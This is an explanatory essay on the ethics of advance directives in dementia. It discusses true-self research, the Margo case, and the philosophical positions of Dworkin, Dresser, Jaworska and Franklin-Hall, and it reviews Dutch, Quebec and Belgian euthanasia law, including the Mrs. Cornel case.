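Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good than in behaviour they consider bad. They also found that observers' own moral values influence this judgement. For example, a man might be attracted to other men and believe that acting on it is a sin. Their findings suggest that, given the same facts about him, an observer who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality will tend to think the attraction expresses his true self, while an observer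 who shares his belief will tend to think the belief does.

The observer's values influence other judgments too. Earlier studies found that people's views about what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he has shown weakness of will all depend on whether they approve of what he does. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2015) report five experiments that trace this to beliefs about the true self. The finding about weakness of will is also a problem for Ulysses contracts, because it gives another reason to doubt that Anna's family are impartial when they say the mania has overpowered her.

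When the idealist calls her future conservatism a corruption, she may therefore be expressing little more than her dislike of conservatism. She could instead describe the process, as the test of distrusting the process requires, and say that comfort and rich friends will have changed her mind. But her dislike may still shape that explanation, because people's values affect which processes they notice. In other experiments, both liberals and conservatives attributed support for the rival ideology more to people's surroundings, and less to their agency, than support for their own ideology. A conservative uncle who said that the idealist picked up her politics from her friends at university would be giving the same kind of explanation for the same kind of reason.

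None of this shows that either of them is wrong, but each needs evidence that doesn't depend on disliking the result. If people who came into money by luck moved to the right, and otherwise similar people did not, the idealist would have some reason to distrust what wealth might do to her. She could also ask whether she would accept her own explanation if the change went the other way. If she would say that a banker who became a socialist after marrying into a socialist family had finally seen the truth, she does not object to people taking their politics from those around them.

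The same habit affects judgments about whether a person is still the same after a change. People think someone is more likely to have remained the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse, a finding discussed in a symposium on Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*. Tobia suggests that this may influence whether they think an advance directive, a person's instructions about her later care, still applies to her. Earp, Lewis and colleagues, in *Experimental philosophical bioethics of personal identity*, include directives, addiction and the effects of brain stimulation among the areas where such judgments could matter.

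Some experimenters have studied directives using short invented stories about a patient whose present wishes conflict with her earlier instructions. Participants who thought the patient was still her true self tended to set the instructions aside and follow what she wanted now. They apparently reasoned somewhat as the Russian's wife did, except that she thought her husband was gone, while they deferred to the patient because they thought she was still there. This result may be surprising, since a person's own instructions seem to bind her more clearly than a stranger's would.

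Together, the two findings suggest that people would let a woman overrule her directive if illness had made her gentler but hold her to it if illness had made her spiteful, even if she understood her situation equally well in both cases. This prediction needs a direct test. If it is correct, a relative who says "that isn't really her" may be expressing his preference for how she was before. Such experiments show how people reach these judgments but don't settle the philosophical dispute over whether a directive should bind.

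### How often a change is a correction

The idealist could use some of this research to estimate how likely her values are to change. But her decision also depends on the relative chances that a change would be corruption, brute change or correction, and the research includes no figures for those.

A questionnaire can show that someone cared about equality at twenty-five and cares less at fifty. To count this change as a correction, a researcher would have to know what caused it and whether that was a good reason. Asking the person is not enough, because people whose values changed through flattery or comfort also believe they have good reasons.

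Researchers could make some progress with corrections that depend on facts by giving young people the information that older people say changed their minds, such as how a housing policy turned out, and seeing how many then agree with the older people. This would not work for what people learn only from experience, or for changes in what people care about once they agree on the facts. It would also show only which information persuades young people, and a misleading report can persuade them too.

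Most people today would call older Americans' shift toward more liberal views on race a correction, and they are right. They know this because they know what was wrong with the old views, some of which rested on falsehoods about other people. The surveys recorded only that the answers had changed, not whether the change was an improvement.

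## In dementia, should the earlier directive or the present wish prevail?

A researcher can ask an older American why her views on race changed, but many people with dementia cannot explain why they have stopped caring about something, and some no longer understand why they ever cared. Dementia is a lasting decline in memory and reasoning, and Alzheimer's disease is its best-known cause. It can take away the ability to weigh reasons, as Anna's mania can, but a person with dementia will not recover. It can also leave her content for years with different concerns, like the idealist who became conservative. Her doctors therefore can't simply copy Anna's psychiatrist, who had good reason to follow the earlier decision, or the idealist's lawyer, who had no good reason to.

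### Margo

Much of the debate concerns Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin retold Firlik's account in *Life's Dominion* (1993). According to *Dementia, identity and the role of friends* (Cowley, 2018), she could not recognise family or friends or remember anything of her life, yet she seemed full of childish delight. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) quotes Firlik's remark that she was "one of the happiest people I have known".

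Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while she was well, signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. It allowed only care that would relieve her symptoms. Bae explains that Margo thought such a life would lack things she considered essential, such as self-awareness. Margo now has dementia and pneumonia. Her doctors could easily cure the pneumonia, but she will die without treatment. Dworkin concludes that they should follow the directive and let her die.

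Medical ethicists commonly tell a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who can't, to follow the patient's directive if there is one. If there is none, the surrogate should work out what the patient would have chosen, and only if she can't do that should she ask what would be good for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that this ordering best suits patients who have lost consciousness, because they have no new interests that could conflict with their old ones. Margo does have new interests, since she enjoys her life and will lose it if her doctors follow the directive.

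### Dworkin on the shape of a life

Dworkin argues that letting Margo die would be good for her. He distinguishes two kinds of interest, which Byers (2020) illustrates in *Eudaimonia and well-being*. Experiential interests concern how things feel, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry or the warmth of a heater on a cold day. Critical interests concern what gives a life its shape and meaning. No single experience satisfies them, and they can be met or thwarted without the person knowing it. For example, if a botanist wants her life's catalogue of mosses to be accurate, an error that someone introduces after she retires harms that interest even if she never hears of it.

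People often put critical interests ahead of comfort, as when a student spends a holiday studying a dull subject that her career requires. Dworkin thinks that someone with dementia as serious as Margo's has lost any sense of her life as a whole, so her only present interests are experiential, and her critical interests are the ones she had before. They include an interest in how her life ends, which he compares to an author's interest in how a story ends. Treatment would give Margo more pleasant days, but also an ending that, by her own standards, makes her life worse.

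Byers objects that this lets dementia spoil a good life in retrospect and gives Margo's present happiness very little value. The objection has some force. A teacher who taught well for forty years did so whatever happens to her in a nursing home, and it isn't obvious why some cheerful months there should make her life worse. Dworkin could answer that such months make Margo's life worse only because she thought they would. He held that nothing improves a person's life in this deeper sense unless she sees value in it. But the Margo who has pneumonia no longer sees any value in the ending she once wanted, so he has to explain why her earlier view should still count.

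Even if the shape of someone's life matters, it need not outweigh everything else. Franklin-Hall points out in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) that avoiding intense and prolonged pain matters more than a tiny improvement in that shape. Presumably a large amount of happiness could also matter more.

### Dworkin on autonomy

Dworkin also argues that Margo has a right to have her directive followed, whether or not it is good for her. This argument depends on what autonomy is for. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that what he calls the evidentiary view only partly explains why we respect people's decisions. On this view, we respect them because people usually know better than others what is good for them. If that were the only reason, directives would have little authority, since people are poor judges of what would be best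 for them in a condition they have never experienced. But we also respect decisions that people don't think are good for themselves, as when they smoke despite believing they would be better off stopping, or refuse treatment they need so that someone else can have it.

Dworkin therefore prefers what he calls the integrity view. On this view, autonomy lets each person shape her own life according to a coherent sense of what matters, and makes her responsible for the result. The right to autonomy protects her capacity to do this, so she keeps the right even when she makes foolish or impulsive choices. A person with mild dementia still has the right if her choices are fairly stable and fit the life she has led. She loses it if her demands keep contradicting each other, however firmly she makes each one. Dworkin means a general capacity to see a decision as part of a life, which someone may have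 even if she can't manage her investments.

*Advance decisions in dementia* argues, against Dworkin, that patients with dementia keep some right to autonomy in the present because exercising it gives them a sense of liberty. That is a good reason to let Margo choose her own clothes and company, but a weaker one to let her cancel a directive, because a patient can have a sense of liberty even while others quietly make the important decisions.

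Dworkin defends precedent autonomy, the claim that a competent person's past decision still governs her treatment after she has lost the ability to make one. He argues that if the purpose of autonomy is to let people shape their whole lives, it should also cover what happens to them when they can no longer decide. He requires an actual decision about the condition the patient is now in. If Margo had signed nothing, her relatives could have said that she was an active, proud woman who would have hated living like this. Their account would help her doctors judge what is good for her, but it wouldn't be an exercise of her autonomy.

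### The Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood

One might object that a person's present decision ordinarily overrides her past ones, as when a diner changes her order. Dworkin answers with the example of a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document refusing them even if he later asks for one out of weakness. After an accident, he needs blood to survive and pleads for it. Dworkin believes that if the man is thinking clearly, the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow.

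Now suppose that the accident has also deranged him for a time. He still asks for blood, and if he gets it he will recover his reason and be appalled. Here Dworkin thinks the doctors would violate the man's autonomy by giving it to him. The man wants the blood and would regret it in both versions, so neither fact explains why the doctors should treat the requests differently. Dworkin concludes that a later request cancels an earlier decision only if the person still has the capacity for autonomy when making the request.

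Margo has lost that capacity, so on Dworkin's view she could not cancel her directive even if she begged to live. He accepts that many people would be outraged if doctors let such a patient die. He says the doctors may have other good reasons to treat her, such as the inhumanity of refusing, but insists that treating her would go against her autonomy.

The two versions show that expected regret is not enough to justify withholding blood from a man who is thinking clearly, but it may still matter when he is deranged. The deranged man cannot exercise his judgment now and would later have to live with something he regards as worse than death, and both facts may be needed to justify withholding the blood. To test this, suppose that he will stay deranged for life but will be cheerful and never think of his religion again. It is much less clear that the doctors would wrong this man by saving him.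 He resembles Margo, who would not recover her reason and be appalled that doctors had cured her pneumonia.

A defender of Dworkin could reply that later regret is a poor guide, just as Schelling doubted that Ahab's thanks would prove the sailors right. That is fair, but the argument must then rest entirely on the value of shaping one's whole life. People who care less about this than Dworkin does, or who think its value has limits once someone can enjoy her life without it, will not accept the conclusion. *Dementia Decision Making* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, observes that autonomy is hard to define for people with dementia as they depend more on their carers. It proposes basing end-of-life plans on a person's legacy instead.

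### Dresser's case for the patient as she is now

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995) starts from the patient's present condition. She argues that if a patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten her death. She bases this on claims about what interests are and what a person can know when writing a directive.

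She holds that a patient's interests depend on what the patient can now experience and care about. In a 1986 article that Franklin-Hall quotes, she called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely damaged minds. Margo has an interest in company and comfort because she responds to them, but she can't have a present interest in the shape of her life if she has no idea that it has one. A surrogate can change only the rest of Margo's life, not the years in which she cared about its shape.

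The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins has made this thought more precise. On her principle, as Franklin-Hall explains it, something can be good for a person at a given time only if she responds well to it then, or would if she knew about it. A man whose friends mock him behind his back is worse off even if he never finds out, because he would mind if he knew. But if a nurse told Margo that dying of pneumonia would keep her life true to her ideals, this would mean nothing to her, so on this principle such a death would not be good for her.

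Franklin-Hall replies with the story of Jay, who abandoned his family while struggling with alcohol. Twenty-five years later, Jay writes to his daughter, hoping above all that she will forgive him. When she leaves a message saying that she does, he is so ill that her voice annoys him, and he dies before he feels any better. Hawkins's principle implies that her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because illness was keeping Jay from responding as himself. In his view, a person's considered outlook counts rather than the state he happens to be in. From there, he says, it is a short step to counting an outlook that dementia has taken away.

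That step seems harder to justify than he suggests. Jay still had his wish for forgiveness, and an hour without nausea would probably have brought it back to mind, whereas rest won't restore Margo's concern for the shape of her life. Dresser could accept that Jay benefited and still say that a person's considered outlook has to exist somewhere in her present mind. Franklin-Hall regards a version of this reply as the most plausible basis for Dresser's position.

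Dresser also claims that nobody can know before her dementia begins how it will change her values or what she will enjoy. A healthy woman tends to picture herself trapped in a patient's life with her present mind. In *Precommitment*, Dresser (2003) argues more generally that binding oneself in advance is a poor way to settle questions about life-sustaining treatment, and cites research on the problems with directives. The comparison with Anna supports Dresser, because Anna had been through three manias when she signed her contract, whereas nobody recovers from advanced dementia to write a better-informed directive.

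The philosopher Emily Walsh goes further in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, arguing that dementia is a transformative experience that changes how a person thinks and what she prefers, and that the new preferences are legitimate and ought to have weight. Franklin-Hall agrees that a patient may learn something from the experience. But he thinks we can sometimes tell what caused a change, and he doubts that someone who stops caring about her children has learned anything.

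Ignorance also undermines some directives more than others. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong, and her doctors can treat her pneumonia because they can reasonably believe she would have agreed had she known. But some people object to dementia even if they will be happy in it. The legal scholar Norman Cantor, whose view Byers discusses, thinks that living with dementia, contentedly or not, would conflict with his idea of dignity, and he cares how people will remember the personality he has cultivated. He considers a directive to withdraw food and water at a stage he would specify, with drugs to prevent discomfort, because he might otherwise live for years without an infection that doctors could leave untreated. Telling Cantor that he may be happy would not change his mind, so Dresser needs her claim about present interests to justify setting his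 directive aside.

### Whether the woman who signed still exists

Someone might reject Margo's directive on grounds of personal identity, regardless of her interests or what she knew. Some philosophers influenced by Parfit think identity depends on memory and character. If they are right, and dementia destroys enough of both, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. The patient with pneumonia is then a different person who, like the new captain in the earlier example, never gave the order, so the directive is one person's order to let another die.

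Dworkin replied that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and admitted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he were wrong. Franklin-Hall's reply does not need a theory of identity. Many people lose one of their old values but keep enough memory and personality that it would be hard to deny they are the same person. Mr. Amato, one of his examples, has stopped caring about privacy, but nobody would say he is a different person. So the identity argument could apply at most to patients who have lost nearly all their memory and personality.

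Other philosophers accept that identity survives but think it isn't what matters most. According to Byers, Jeff McMahan holds that a person lasts as long as enough of her brain survives to keep her capable of consciousness, so Margo is still the woman who signed. But he thinks the strength of her interests depends on how rich her mental life is and how far it reaches into the past and future. In late dementia, he says, a person is "barely there at all", and her interests count for much less than those she had before. David DeGrazia thinks a human being is an animal that lasts as long as its body lives, but that people care more about the life story they identify with. Both use these views to support the directive.

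The weak connections between the two stages of Margo's life could support the other side equally well. If Margo is only faintly connected to the woman who signed the directive, it is unclear why that woman's wishes should decide whether Margo lives. Anyone who believed that dementia had created a new person would also have to accept that she had no house, no children and no savings to pay for her care. Relatives who visit don't think they are visiting a stranger. Even if dementia did create a different person, it isn't obvious what would follow for directives, a question that Persad (2019) takes up in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*.

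The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil instead describes dementia as the disintegration of a self, with no new self formed. This fits Margo better than the idea of a replacement. The new captain has plans of his own and can give orders in place of the old ones. Margo enjoys what is in front of her, but so far as anyone can tell she has not formed a new idea of how to live to replace the one in her directive. If so, following the directive would wrong no successor. But it does not follow that her doctors should obey it, because a person whose self is disintegrating can still be happy or afraid, and she is the one who will die if they do.

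### Jaworska on patients who can still value

Dworkin and Dresser both describe patients with dementia as living mostly from one experience to the next. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) argues that this underestimates many of them. She accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes his claim that such patients can no longer form critical interests. As she explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the ability to hold values and the ability to work out how to act on them as a single ability, though Alzheimer's disease often destroys them at different times. A woman in its middle stages may still be convinced that she should help other people but forget, within minutes, whom she was going to help and how.

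Jaworska thinks that the ability to value matters more of the two, and that a surrogate can supply the other. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A person who values her family can give some reason why it is good, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel pride or shame over how she treats it. She can do this without a view of her life as a whole. Suppose a woman once prized independence above everything and signed a directive against prolonging her life with Alzheimer's disease. She no longer values independence but still values her ties to her family. On Jaworska's view, she has a strong interest in living, and her surrogate should act on that interest rather than on the directive.

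This principle does not always favour longer life. Jaworska gives the example of Mr. O'Connor, who was so religious that he thought it unacceptable to refuse life-saving treatment for any reason. His faith faded as Alzheimer's disease damaged his ability to reason. Now he is grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. If he can still value things in Jaworska's sense, his present outlook counts and his former faith does not override it.

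In later work she lowered the threshold from valuing to caring. A person cares about something if her feelings depend strongly and lastingly on how it fares, so that she is anxious when it is in danger and relieved when it is safe. She does not have to judge it good. Others should turn to what a person used to value only when she can no longer care about anything.

Jaworska's verdict on Margo depends on facts that the usual accounts of her leave open. Byers describes Margo as very sociable. If she grows attached to one of the nurses, misses her on her days off and brightens when she returns, she still cares, and her doctors should treat the pneumonia. If her delight ends as soon as its cause is out of sight, she probably doesn't care about anything in this sense. Jaworska would then turn to Margo's former values and so, like Dworkin, to the directive. This result is awkward because Margo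 might be equally happy in either case and lose just as many good days if she went untreated.

### The Revision Model

Franklin-Hall tests these views on smaller matters than life and death. His Mr. Amato has Alzheimer's disease and has lived fairly contentedly in a care home for two years, with friends and group activities. His children discover that he walks around half undressed and has little privacy in his room. The staff tell them it is easiest not to worry about it, since he doesn't seem to mind. But he used to think that privacy and propriety were part of living with dignity. Ms. Bell lives at home with fairly advanced dementia and takes real joy in giving family heirlooms to her neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family once meant a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she usually makes a joke and changes the subject.

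Ms. Bell still cares about making others happy, so on Jaworska's later view her present outlook settles what is good for her, and her old wish about the heirlooms no longer counts. Franklin-Hall finds this odd. If Ms. Bell lost her concern for the heirlooms at eighty-five and could no longer care about anything by eighty-eight, keeping them in the family would stop being good for her at eighty-five and become good for her again at eighty-eight. He also imagines Ms. Henderson, who always gave a tenth of her income to her church but no longer understands why. He sees no reason why the gifts' importance to her should depend on whether she still cares about something unrelated.

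He therefore proposes the Revision Model, which considers each value separately. Normally a person's present values replace her earlier ones because she has made up her mind again. She is answerable for the change, in the sense that it makes sense to ask her why she made it. This is true even if she never deliberated and only let an old ideal fade, provided she could still have thought about it. Parfit's Russian is answerable at fifty, and so is the idealist.

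But if dementia has made a person unable to understand and appreciate an old value, she has not revised it. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says of such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". The value is still hers, and serving it is still good for her, although she may now have other interests that are good for her too. Mr. Amato may know what privacy is but be unable to feel why it mattered to him. If so, the value is still attributable to him, as Franklin-Hall's condition for Ulysses contracts requires, and his children serve his interests when they ask the staff to keep him dressed.

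A person can lose an old outlook and still be able to understand it. Don once wanted to be a bachelor for life, but he is now so happy with his wife and child that his old outlook seems alien to him. He can still see what attracted him to a life without family duties, so he has revised his value. A woman who loses all her memories in an accident but keeps her reason can also consider her former values once somebody tells her what they were. Franklin-Hall admits that the difference between Don and Mr. Amato may be one of degree.

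Some old values lapse anyway because the person's reason for holding them no longer applies. Wendy Mitchell, who writes about her own early dementia, used to love the bustle of a city and now spends hours looking at the view from a window. If she valued the city for how it made her feel, and it no longer makes her feel that way, following her old preference would not give her what she valued. Franklin-Hall would also give less weight to an old judgment that depended on a false prediction, for example that life with dementia would be unbearable. The values most likely to last include finishing a project, keeping up family ties and being treated a certain way by others, since a person may want these things even if she stops being aware of them.

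When an old value conflicts with a present concern, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining a conversation with the patient as she was just before the illness. In it, she can see herself as she is now and sympathises with what she now enjoys. She is asked what she would want done if she knew she was about to take that patient's place. The healthy Ms. Bell might be glad that she now enjoys giving things away and let some of the heirlooms go, but ask her daughter to keep the ones that had been in the family longest. This partly answers Dresser's complaint about ignorance, because the woman in the conversation knows how her dementia has turned out.

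But she still judges by her old standards, and her judgment is final. Franklin-Hall defends this by arguing that only the unimpaired person can consider both outlooks. In practice, relatives or doctors have to imagine her answer, and studies of the "true self" suggest that they will tend to attribute their own values to her. For example, a son who never liked the neighbours may be sure that his mother would have wanted the silver back from them.

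Some people with dementia dislike any approach that looks back like this. Christine Bryden, who has lived with it for many years, writes that she finds meaning in the present moment and not in past events. Franklin-Hall answers that a diagnosis doesn't entitle anyone to assume that a patient can't revise her values, and that except in the most severe cases others should first talk with her about her past outlook. He adds that an interest does not by itself justify interfering with someone, especially if doing so would seriously harm her. If Mr. Amato screams when anyone dresses him, respecting his former sense of propriety may not justify the distress.

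Franklin-Hall limits the Revision Model to what is good for a person. He sets aside her right to control her own life, which is the basis of Dworkin's argument from autonomy, and the interests of everyone else. He avoids examples about refusing life-saving treatment because he thinks such high stakes distort judgments about whether old values matter at all. He says his conclusions bear on those cases but won't settle them.

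### Loss of reason, change of values, or both

The underlying question in these disagreements is whether dementia is more like the sirens' song or the idealist's change of mind. It resembles both in some ways. Like Ulysses, Margo can no longer judge by her own earlier standards, and her contentment gives her no grounds to revise them. But Ulysses soon recovered and could tell the crew whether they had done what he wanted. Margo will not recover, so she will never be able to tell her doctors whether they were right to follow or ignore her directive.

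Like the idealist, Margo has a lasting new outlook and is at ease with it. But the idealist can remember why she signed the deed and explain what she now thinks was wrong with it, so her lawyer has an argument to consider. If a doctor reads Margo her directive, she may smile and ask about lunch, but that is not an objection to what she wrote.

The table shows how each view of what has happened to Margo leads to a verdict on her pneumonia.

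| View | What has happened to Margo | What the doctors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | She has lost the general capacity to revise her decisions, so her old ones still stand | Follow the directive |
| Dresser | Her interests now depend only on what she can still experience and care about, whatever caused the change | Treat her while she enjoys her life |
| The different-person argument | Another person has replaced the woman who signed | Treat her, since she never signed anything |
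| Jaworska | If she can still value or care, her values have changed as anyone's may; if not, only her old ones remain | Treat her if she can still value or care; otherwise follow the directive |
| Franklin-Hall | She has lost her reason about each old value she can't understand, but her present concerns count too | Weigh both; the model does not settle the case |

Franklin-Hall gives the most accurate description, because dementia does not affect all of a person's values at once. Early on, a woman who once dreaded dependence may find that she doesn't mind being helped. If she still remembers why she dreaded it and says she was wrong, her values have sincerely changed, and nobody should stop her from tearing up her directive. Two years later she may have lost her religion, as Mr. O'Connor did, without being able to think about it, which is a loss of reason about that value. Her love for her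 sister may still be unchanged.

By this standard, Margo has lost her reason with respect to the ideal behind her directive, so Dworkin is right that she has not cancelled it. But Anna's inability to cancel her contract was only part of the case for treating her. Unlike Anna, Margo had never lived through the condition when she signed, and she will not recover from it. Dresser and Franklin-Hall disagree about whether she still has the interest she meant to protect. Her directive therefore has less support than Anna's contract, and she would lose much more than Anna if it were followed.

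How much weight an old value should have probably depends on how much the patient would lose now if it were followed. Mr. Amato loses almost nothing if a nurse closes his door and buttons his shirt, so the nurse can follow his old value even if it has become fairly weak. Margo would lose every good day she has left if her pneumonia went untreated. If she refused treatment because she expected to suffer, her doctors should cure the pneumonia. If she wrote, as Cantor might, that she would rather die than be happy in that condition, the decision is much harder. To treat her, her doctors would have to override a choice that was fully hers and protect pleasures she had decided were not worth having. Even so, the case for treating her seems somewhat better, since only she would bear the loss and she no longer cares about the ideal behind her refusal.

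The case for following the directive grows stronger as Margo loses her pleasures to the illness. If she later becomes frightened and in pain, and her carers can do little to comfort her, a directive against prolonging her life no longer conflicts with anything she enjoys. Dworkin would still tell her doctors to follow it, and Dresser's defence of patients who can enjoy their lives would give them no reason to refuse.

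## What do law and practice do when a patient resists her own directive?

Margo's directive only refused treatment. In the Netherlands a person can also ask in advance for euthanasia. In 2016 a doctor there acted on such a directive, although the patient no longer understood it and had never said yes when asked if she wanted to die.

### The euthanasia of Mrs. Cornel

Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the patient Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When she learned in 2012 that she had the disease too, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, but "when I am still passably conscious". She definitely did not want to enter a home for people with dementia. In January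 2015 she replaced the directive's opening sentence with a request for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". Her doctors thought she was competent both times.

The printed form she used also included a clause in which the signer accepted that a doctor might act on a request "about which I might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious". This is the closest her directive comes to Ulysses's order to ignore his pleas. But Ulysses told his crew exactly what he would do and how to respond, whereas the clause doesn't mention a patient who says no.

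Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, reports that during her last year at home Mrs. Cornel often said she wanted to die, but always added "but not now". She entered a nursing home in March 2016. She was calm most mornings, but otherwise mainly anxious, angry or in despair, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet she never said yes when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked on three occasions whether to help her die. Once she looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Buijsen adds that a doctor who later gave evidence had found her cheerful when he saw her.

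Arends watched Mrs. Cornel for a month and consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family, who all agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the directive applied. On the day, Arends secretly put a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee. Mrs. Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting a second drug to put her into a coma. Her son-in-law laid her back down and Arends injected the rest. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

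### The rulings on the doctor

Euthanasia is still a crime in the Netherlands, but a doctor is not punished if she meets certain requirements, including being satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002, a written directive has been able to replace a spoken request if the patient can no longer express her will.

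A regional review committee, which checks such cases afterwards, found that Arends had broken the rules. It thought the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and left it unclear whether Mrs. Cornel wanted the document to replace a spoken request. It also said that Arends should have stopped when Mrs. Cornel tried to sit up. A disciplinary board objected to the hidden sedative and to Arends's statement that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs. Cornel had said she didn't want euthanasia. The board reprimanded Arends, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning.

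Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case under the 2002 law. They argued that a doctor must check a directive with any patient who can still say coherently whether she wants to live. In 2019 a court in The Hague rejected this argument and acquitted Arends. It reasoned that if Mrs. Cornel had to choose for herself when to die, her directive would only have announced a later request and would have been useless once she lost her reason.

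Buijsen thinks it remains a mystery why she added the words about choosing the time. Wijsbek and Nys point out that the Dutch medical association at the time required patients to confirm their request before the doctor gave the drugs, and that a geriatrician had told her this. This explanation is plausible and supports the court's view that she didn't intend to cancel the rest of the directive. But it also suggests that she signed it expecting to be asked again.

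The Procurator General, a senior legal official, took both the criminal and the disciplinary case to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands so that it could clarify the law, as the court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019) explains. In April 2020 the court upheld the acquittal and overturned the disciplinary decision.

### What a doctor may infer from words and resistance

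According to the English summary by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020), the patient must have specifically requested euthanasia in her directive in case advanced dementia leaves her unable to express her will. When interpreting the directive, the doctor may consider her intentions as well as its wording. But the doctor must not go ahead if her words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she described. The review committees (RTE) have turned the ruling into guidance for doctors. The table summarises what the RTE's *Euthanasiecode* (2026) allows a doctor to conclude.

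| What the doctor observes | What she may conclude |
|---|---|
| The patient said she no longer wanted euthanasia while she could still decide about it | She withdrew or changed her directive, so euthanasia cannot go ahead on it |
| The patient clearly says, or consistently shows, something that conflicts with her directive after losing that ability | She has not withdrawn it, but the situation she foresaw may not have arisen, in which case euthanasia cannot go ahead |
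| The patient is in the situation she described but does not seem to be suffering | Euthanasia cannot go ahead, because being in that situation is not enough |
| There are signs that the patient may become agitated during the procedure | She may need a sedative first |

The doctor must try to talk with the patient about what is going to happen, unless this would upset her or she could not understand it. But the doctor does not have to ask whether the patient wants to live or die. The Code says that requiring this would undermine the directive, which is meant for people who can no longer answer.

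So a patient who has lost her reason cannot cancel her directive, but her words are still evidence of how she is. This distinction seems sensible, and it should apply to her requests as well as her refusals. When Mrs. Cornel told the staff that she wanted to die, her words were evidence of distress, but they were not a legal request for euthanasia, because she no longer understood what it was. Likewise, "not now" was some evidence that she could still bear her life. Arends was therefore wrong to suggest that a refusal could have made no difference, although the other evidence of suffering was strong.

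The rule on sedatives is harder to defend. A doctor who sedates a patient to prevent a confused struggle also prevents her from showing that she doesn't want to die. The doctor therefore needs to look carefully for signs of refusal before sedating her, because the patient probably won't show any afterward.

### How often doctors act on these directives

The RTE's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, counts 10,341 cases of euthanasia reported in 2025, 499 of them for dementia. In 492 of the dementia cases, the patient could still decide about euthanasia. The other seven, about 1.4%, were based on an earlier directive. The committees also assessed four such cases left over from 2024, so they assessed eleven in 2025.

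These cases are still rare, but they have become more common since the ruling. Den Hartogh (2024) gives the yearly numbers from 2018 to 2023 as 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 9. NL Times' *Dutch doctors group issues new euthanasia guidelines concerning people with dementia* reported that, after the ruling, the Dutch medical association broadened its guideline to allow euthanasia for patients who could no longer discuss it with their doctors. This may explain part of the rise, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

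Members of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, noted that there were few cases in 2024, although many people have directives. The annual report can't explain the difference because it doesn't count refused requests. Some patients with directives may be content, some may have asked for euthanasia while they still could, and some may not have found a willing doctor.

Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld* (2026) describes a nursing-home doctor who declined to act on the directive of a woman with dementia. Her children had pressed him to act on it because she had never wanted to live like this. He told an adviser at the centre, which supports doctors with euthanasia requests, that the woman was lying comfortably in bed. He saw no present suffering, and the adviser supported his decision. A contented patient like Margo could not receive euthanasia under the Dutch rules either, however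 clearly she had asked for it.

The RTE report includes a case with the opposite result. A woman in her sixties had written a directive six years before she died and had discussed it repeatedly with her family doctor. In the nursing home she wandered the corridors crying out, and no medicine or care made her comfortable. Her own doctor would not perform euthanasia on a patient who could no longer decide, so a relative turned to the Expertisecentrum. A doctor from there visited her six times and found nothing in her words or behaviour that went against the directive, so there was no refusal to account for, as there was in Mrs. Cornel's case. The committee approved the euthanasia.

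### Quebec and Belgium

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. A person whose serious and incurable illness will take away her ability to consent must describe the clinical signs that should count as her consent once they appear. If she shows a refusal when the time comes, the doctor or nurse must respect it, even though she can no longer decide about her request.

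This protects an objecting patient more firmly than the Dutch rule does. But she may lose what she carefully asked for because of something she says without understanding it. Someone must also decide what counts as a refusal. A patient who says "no" whenever a nurse touches her may be objecting to being touched rather than to dying.

Belgium doesn't allow advance euthanasia requests for dementia. Doctors there may act on an advance declaration only if the patient is in an irreversible coma, as Het Nieuwsblad's *Vorig jaar moesten 77 mensen net als Lode Deconinck te vroeg euthanasie* (2026) explains. In 2025, only 6 of 4,486 euthanasia cases were based on such a declaration, according to the Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie, the country's review commission.

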